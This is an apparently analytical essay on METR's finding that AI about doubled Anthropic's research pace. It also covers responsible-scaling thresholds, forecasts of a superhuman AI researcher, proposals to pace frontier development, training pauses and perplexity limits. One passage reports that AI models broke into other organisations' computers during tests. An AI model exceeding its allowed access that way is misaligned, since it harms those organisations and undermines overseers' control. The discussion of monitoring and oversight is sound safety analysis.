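S is the score, C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. A 2023 model and a 2026 model may have no useful test in common, but all the models can be placed on one scale because those from the years between have scores on both older and newer tests.

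To compare how fast models improved before and after October 2025, one can plot each model's ability against its date, fit one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divide the second slope by the first. With invented numbers, if scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year after, the ratio would be 1.9.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress accelerated by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means it made almost two years of progress in one. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is about 2, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

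The result depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies them as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. He reports that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in Anthropic's system card (safety report) for a Haiku model. Internal models are usually ahead of public ones, so adding them mainly to the recent period could exaggerate the change, though METR also had one unreleased model from 2022.

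A low starting rate would also exaggerate the acceleration. If the true earlier rate in the invented example was 13 points a year instead of 10, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. To explain the difference, it suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores indicate, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, favours something like the first explanation, arguing that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. If he is right, Anthropic's pace should drop now that it has caught up.

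### How much of the extra speed comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. Anthropic uses far more compute than it used to, but its compute was already growing quickly before October 2025. If compute triples every year both before and after that date, it adds about the same amount to both growth rates and can't explain the difference between them.

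METR also considered whether hiring, new data or a research breakthrough had caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, any of these might have started it, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted so long. METR guesses that AI now causes perhaps 80% of the extra speed. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown since.

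The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used METR's findings to estimate how much AI alone sped up progress. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and attributing 80% of that increase to AI gives 0.72, so AI by itself would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Treating the causes as multipliers instead gives 1.9^0.8, which also rounds to 1.7. The estimate varies considerably across METR's stated range of uncertainty.

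| Overall speed (old rate = 1) | Speed from AI alone, if AI causes half the gain | Speed from AI alone, if AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. Part of the disagreement may be about labels, since when Anthropic spends more on running Claude as a research assistant, an economist can count the effect as the result of spending and METR can count it as AI's contribution.

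Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that could arise over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no evidence of a serious one. Mowshowitz goes further, writing that there are no clear bottlenecks. But METR changed its mind several times as it received more detail, and says it isn't confident in its current view. A shortage missed in an 11-week study could still appear when agents run ten times as many experiments.

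### Why staff feel 12 times as productive

Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had reported about half that figure. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

Both numbers could be right, because research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase when staff work faster. Earlier estimates of this effect differ. Benjamin Todd estimated that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up progress 1.2 times. If the same relationship holds for larger gains, a 12-fold gain would speed up progress about 2.6 times, and a 1.7-fold speed-up would need staff to be only about four times as productive. By this conversion, Anthropic's employees overestimate their gains about threefold. Ryan Greenblatt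 thought that engineers working ten times as fast would speed up progress 1.7 times, which would make the employees' 12-fold estimate nearly right.

But Greenblatt's figure covers only engineering, while the employees were describing all their work. Speeding up all work should help more than speeding up engineering alone, so the 12 is probably too high.

People can unintentionally exaggerate how much Claude helps them. A researcher might ask Claude for 20 charts in an afternoon and notice that drawing them by hand would have taken two weeks. Without Claude, she would have drawn only two, and they would have told her most of what she needed to know. The figures also came from interviews and informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR added that its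 own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Productivity can also be estimated from code output, without relying on people's impressions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, put Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. He assumed that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. The real gain is smaller if agents, as Andrej Karpathy complained, write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

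### Tests with clear answers

METR claims a doubling only for "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" work that is harder to define.

This limitation matters for forecasts about AI research. If half the skills that research needs are easy to test and improve 1.9 times as fast as before, while the other half improve at the old rate, the average rate of improvement is 1.45 times the old one. The effect on research could be smaller, because an agent that runs experiments perfectly but misreads an ambiguous result will waste many experiments. OpenAI's records of its agents' work show how large the difference between tests and real research can be, but no comparable figures from Anthropic are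 public.

METR also gives reasons, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. The team disagreed about how to combine all this, but most members settled on about twice the old rate.

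### From "not yet" to a threshold met

Anthropic had committed itself to treating a doubling as a warning sign. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the threshold has two parts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises them:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
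- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, by the time it reaches the threshold. Under the policy, a doubling doesn't count as proof that AI can build its successors.

Over the year, Anthropic's public statements came closer to saying that the threshold had been reached. In its February risk report, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR agreed in May, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate and pointed out that the company had counted one employee's missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly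 speeding up research before it could automate research fully.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

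The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but sensibly thought it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold.

In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. This lower bound is compatible with the figure METR gave six weeks later, but anyone who read only the system card would have had no reason to think the threshold was so close.

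Anthropic then changed its position within days. In the first week of November, it said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed another amendment saying that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, since the first concerns a single released model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

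Whether METR's numbers support that determination depends on how one reads the second part of the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. The overall pace of progress has about doubled, and AI is the most plausible main cause. On a stricter reading, AI alone would have to double the pace, and 1.7 falls short of that. With AI causing 80% of the gain, overall progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate. By basing its determination partly on expectations, Anthropic has avoided waiting for a measurement that might come too late to be useful.

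### What the redactions leave to judge

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, replied on the day of METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. The 10 November filing stated where Anthropic stood but did not include the analysis outsiders would need to check that.

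McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. He points out that OpenAI has published month-by-month success rates for its agents.

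McCandlish's argument is a good reason to hide a training method that works, but a weaker reason to hide a success rate, from which a competitor would learn that something works but not how. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic removed, so they can't say how much of it was methods and how much was results. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that even the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

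Some of the gaps would be easy to close without publishing secrets. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the full report, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's idea of a subpoena. A second group of evaluators could read the full version in confidence and say whether they reached the same estimate. If Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4, anyone could check part of the index by running the public tests on them. But that wouldn't help verify the 80% figure, because METR's reasons for it are mostly redacted.

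### Forecasters move to 2027

METR's report surprised people who followed the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and regards a large revision as a sign that the earlier estimate was wrong.

The AI Futures Project made one of the largest revisions. In August Daniel Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. A SAR is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's report, shows that all the group's forecasters expected a SAR in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down much. They also gave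 a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They estimated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

They used several methods:

| Method | Date it gives for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
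| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method uses the group's model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about how AI progress works. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those, the median arrival date for a SAR was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because an AI that reached 1.7 from a higher starting point is improving less quickly.

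Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Such a surprise could be a reason to doubt either the model or the measurement. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting a doubling if the speed-up were real, and a 10% chance if it were much smaller. Someone who fully trusted the model and started from 4% should then put the probability that the speed-up is real at only 25% (0.032 / 0.128). Someone who thought the model was too cautious and started from 20% should put it at 67%.

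The forecasters had good reason to doubt their model, since most forecasters have underestimated recent progress. But the February date assumes that the 1.7 figure is correct, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up was 1.3, with AI's part of it even smaller. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

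The other methods add less support than the same number of independent methods would, because several depend on Anthropic's own data, including its staff's reports of their productivity and its models' ratings of its research projects. If those figures are too high, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. Most of the simpler methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late. The two errors could cancel out, but nobody knows how large they are.

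Cotra assumes that the acceleration compounds, as in the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe, and her "naive extrapolation" then gives superintelligence within a year. In Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and that research is close to fully automated by the end of the year.

METR's findings justify moving forecasts earlier, because a company that improves twice as fast makes two years of expected progress in one. They give much weaker support for a SAR by early 2027, which would require agents to go from assisting researchers to replacing them within months. At the end of November, Amodei was more cautious than the forecasters. He wrote that no model could build its successor yet but that one might soon, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

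## Whether companies will deliberately slow down

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if companies don't deliberately slow down much. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said the industry should slow down, and both companies had already stopped some of their own work. Forecasters could take a condition like that for granted while every company was going as fast as it could, but now they have to guess what companies will choose to do as well as what the technology allows.

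Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the choice of whether to slow down to the prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer that everyone went slower, but each does worst if it slows down alone. Unless a company can check what its rivals are doing, it has a reason not to slow down.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A copy of the signatory list made that day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324, including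 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, a much smaller request than asking companies to slow down now. OpenAI supported the request as a company, but said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

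Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed such break-ins by their models between July and September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

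METR's later assessment of Anthropic broadly supports that explanation. OpenAI's pretraining results improved much faster in 2026 than before, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. If both companies are right about what drives their own progress, limits on using AI for research would slow Anthropic much more than OpenAI.

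Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access so they could check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democracies would also agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI improves. He expects this to need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. (Competition law restricts what rivals can agree among themselves.) Democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify those governments' compliance.

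When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

### What "an extra year or two" assumes

Amodei wrote that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two, and they used it to make models safer, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. He didn't predict that his plan would gain that much time.

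That condition is hard to meet. He wrote in his November essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for a year on its own would probably fall behind its American rivals. If all the American companies lost a year, a Chinese company that kept up its pace could catch them. The plan therefore works only if American companies slow down together and China either slows down too or finds it harder to catch up.

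According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to make catching up harder by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, strengthening protection against model theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's model.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would also slow China. It takes Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months and adds two months because American companies often keep their best models internal for longer. It also cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead,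 but distillation lets Chinese companies make up about half of that lead. Chinese companies also save money by waiting for training data to get cheaper and by copying methods that American companies have already tested.

If American companies released new models six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy them, so the gap might hardly change. Cutting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect them to lose it. I find this argument convincing for a slowdown of a few months, but less so for one of two years. That is longer than any of these estimates of the lead, and by then Chinese companies might have learned to do without American models.

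Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks even two years would be too short. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei never shows how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

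### Who agreed and who objected

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026). In July, he had told a podcast that society might need time to "harden around" AI's new abilities. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and reposted a warning of his own from 2023. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Hassabis also supported the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September.

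Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the race is dangerous but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leader has something to gain from a rule that stops others from overtaking, but that motive doesn't explain why Altman, whose company was losing ground, agreed within hours.

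President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Trump and Amodei both want to keep China behind. Amodei is stricter on chips. Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips and has held back from harsher action against smuggling and distillation, partly because China could cut off rare earths. If he keeps to these policies, an American slowdown will be riskier than the one Amodei proposes.

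Trump accepts some checks on the companies. In late September he signed an accord with six of them that, according to Amodei, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a law imposing speed limits would need either his signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

The *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, also objected, calling Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. It will be hard to persuade China to join a slowdown while asking Washington to deny it chips, although the two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

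### What has actually stopped

By late July, Altman had said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the August dates in the table. The Associated Press reported the broader pause in September. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the training environments that Anthropic paused, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks.

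| What stopped | When | For how long | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks | Over |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold in August | Until 28 August | Over |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Reported 31 August | Several weeks | Probably over |
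| OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Announced by 25 September | Until it had better safeguards | At least partly over |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Reported 28 September | No new date | Newer GPT-6.2 models released |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it must have resumed some of the work it paused in September, though the release doesn't show when full training resumed. Shelving GPT-6.1 delayed customers only slightly. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, and its successor arrived between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned date, depending on when in October that was.

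Anthropic's delay is the longest of those with a stated length. The company wants to better secure its model weights and improve its models' alignment, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day he announced the delay.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that someone would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead. A third points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to making them safer. If they stay there, that could slow Anthropic more than the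 delay does.

### How far a three-month pause moves a date

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a company is 12 months from a milestone and stops work for three months. If nothing improves during the pause and progress then continues at its old rate, the company reaches the milestone three months later than it would have, on 1 April 2028.

But chips that the company ordered earlier will keep arriving. If its computing power triples every year, it will have 32% more at the end of the pause than at the start (3^0.25 = 1.32). Suppose half of its normal progress comes from adding computing power and half from research. On 1 April 2027 it can start training with the larger stock, and recover the half of the lost progress that depends on chips. Researchers may also keep testing ideas on a small scale. The delay is then:

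delay = p × (1 − s) × (1 − q)

Here p is the length of the pause, s is the share of progress that comes from growing computing power, and q is the speed of research during the pause as a fraction of its normal speed.

| During the three-month pause | Delay | New date |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips and no research | 3 months | 1 April 2028 |
| Chips keep arriving, research stops | 1.5 months | Mid-February 2028 |
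| Chips keep arriving, research runs at half speed | About 3 weeks | Late January 2028 |

This assumes the company can use all the new chips at once. The delay would be longer if the pause frightened investors and the company ordered fewer chips for later years.

The formula helps explain why Lifland's model gives such a small effect for Anthropic's delay. He estimates that stopping pretraining for six weeks while other research continues pushes back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

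Waiting before using new models in AI research has more effect, because the delay recurs with each improvement and weakens the feedback loop. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait. If companies kept to it throughout, Lifland's median estimate is that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These delays are well short of an extra year or two, even though the estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

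### Checking and measuring the pace

A company is more likely to slow down if it can see that its rivals are doing the same. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers, but Mother Jones points out that the company can decide how much access outsiders get. While METR was working on its Anthropic report, the company offered a job to one of the co-authors, who declined it. METR now requires staff in that position to withdraw from the work. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the companies haven't delivered the full access they promised, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

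On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a common measure of pace and published OpenAI's own results. The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in text or code it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. A lower L means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−L) is the typical probability the model gave to the correct token.

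| Model or level | L | Typical probability for the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki proposes that companies agree on a score and promise not to exceed it until they can understand and monitor AI better. One possible condition for going further is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out for signs of trouble. He thinks this is urgent because AI-driven research could produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

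Companies' scores aren't directly comparable yet. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the second model's L will be a third lower. Companies could fix this by measuring per character on the same text, which would have to be new to all of their models.

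A limit on perplexity would also miss progress from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which make a model more capable without improving its pretraining score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. They think the limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it much better than limiting computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

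The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reported that no other developer had publicly agreed to the proposal when Pachocki made it. If the leading companies did adopt a limit, the timing of the next large advance in pretraining would depend on when researchers found a better way to monitor models. Pachocki doesn't expect monitoring research to keep up with the fastest possible progress in pretraining.
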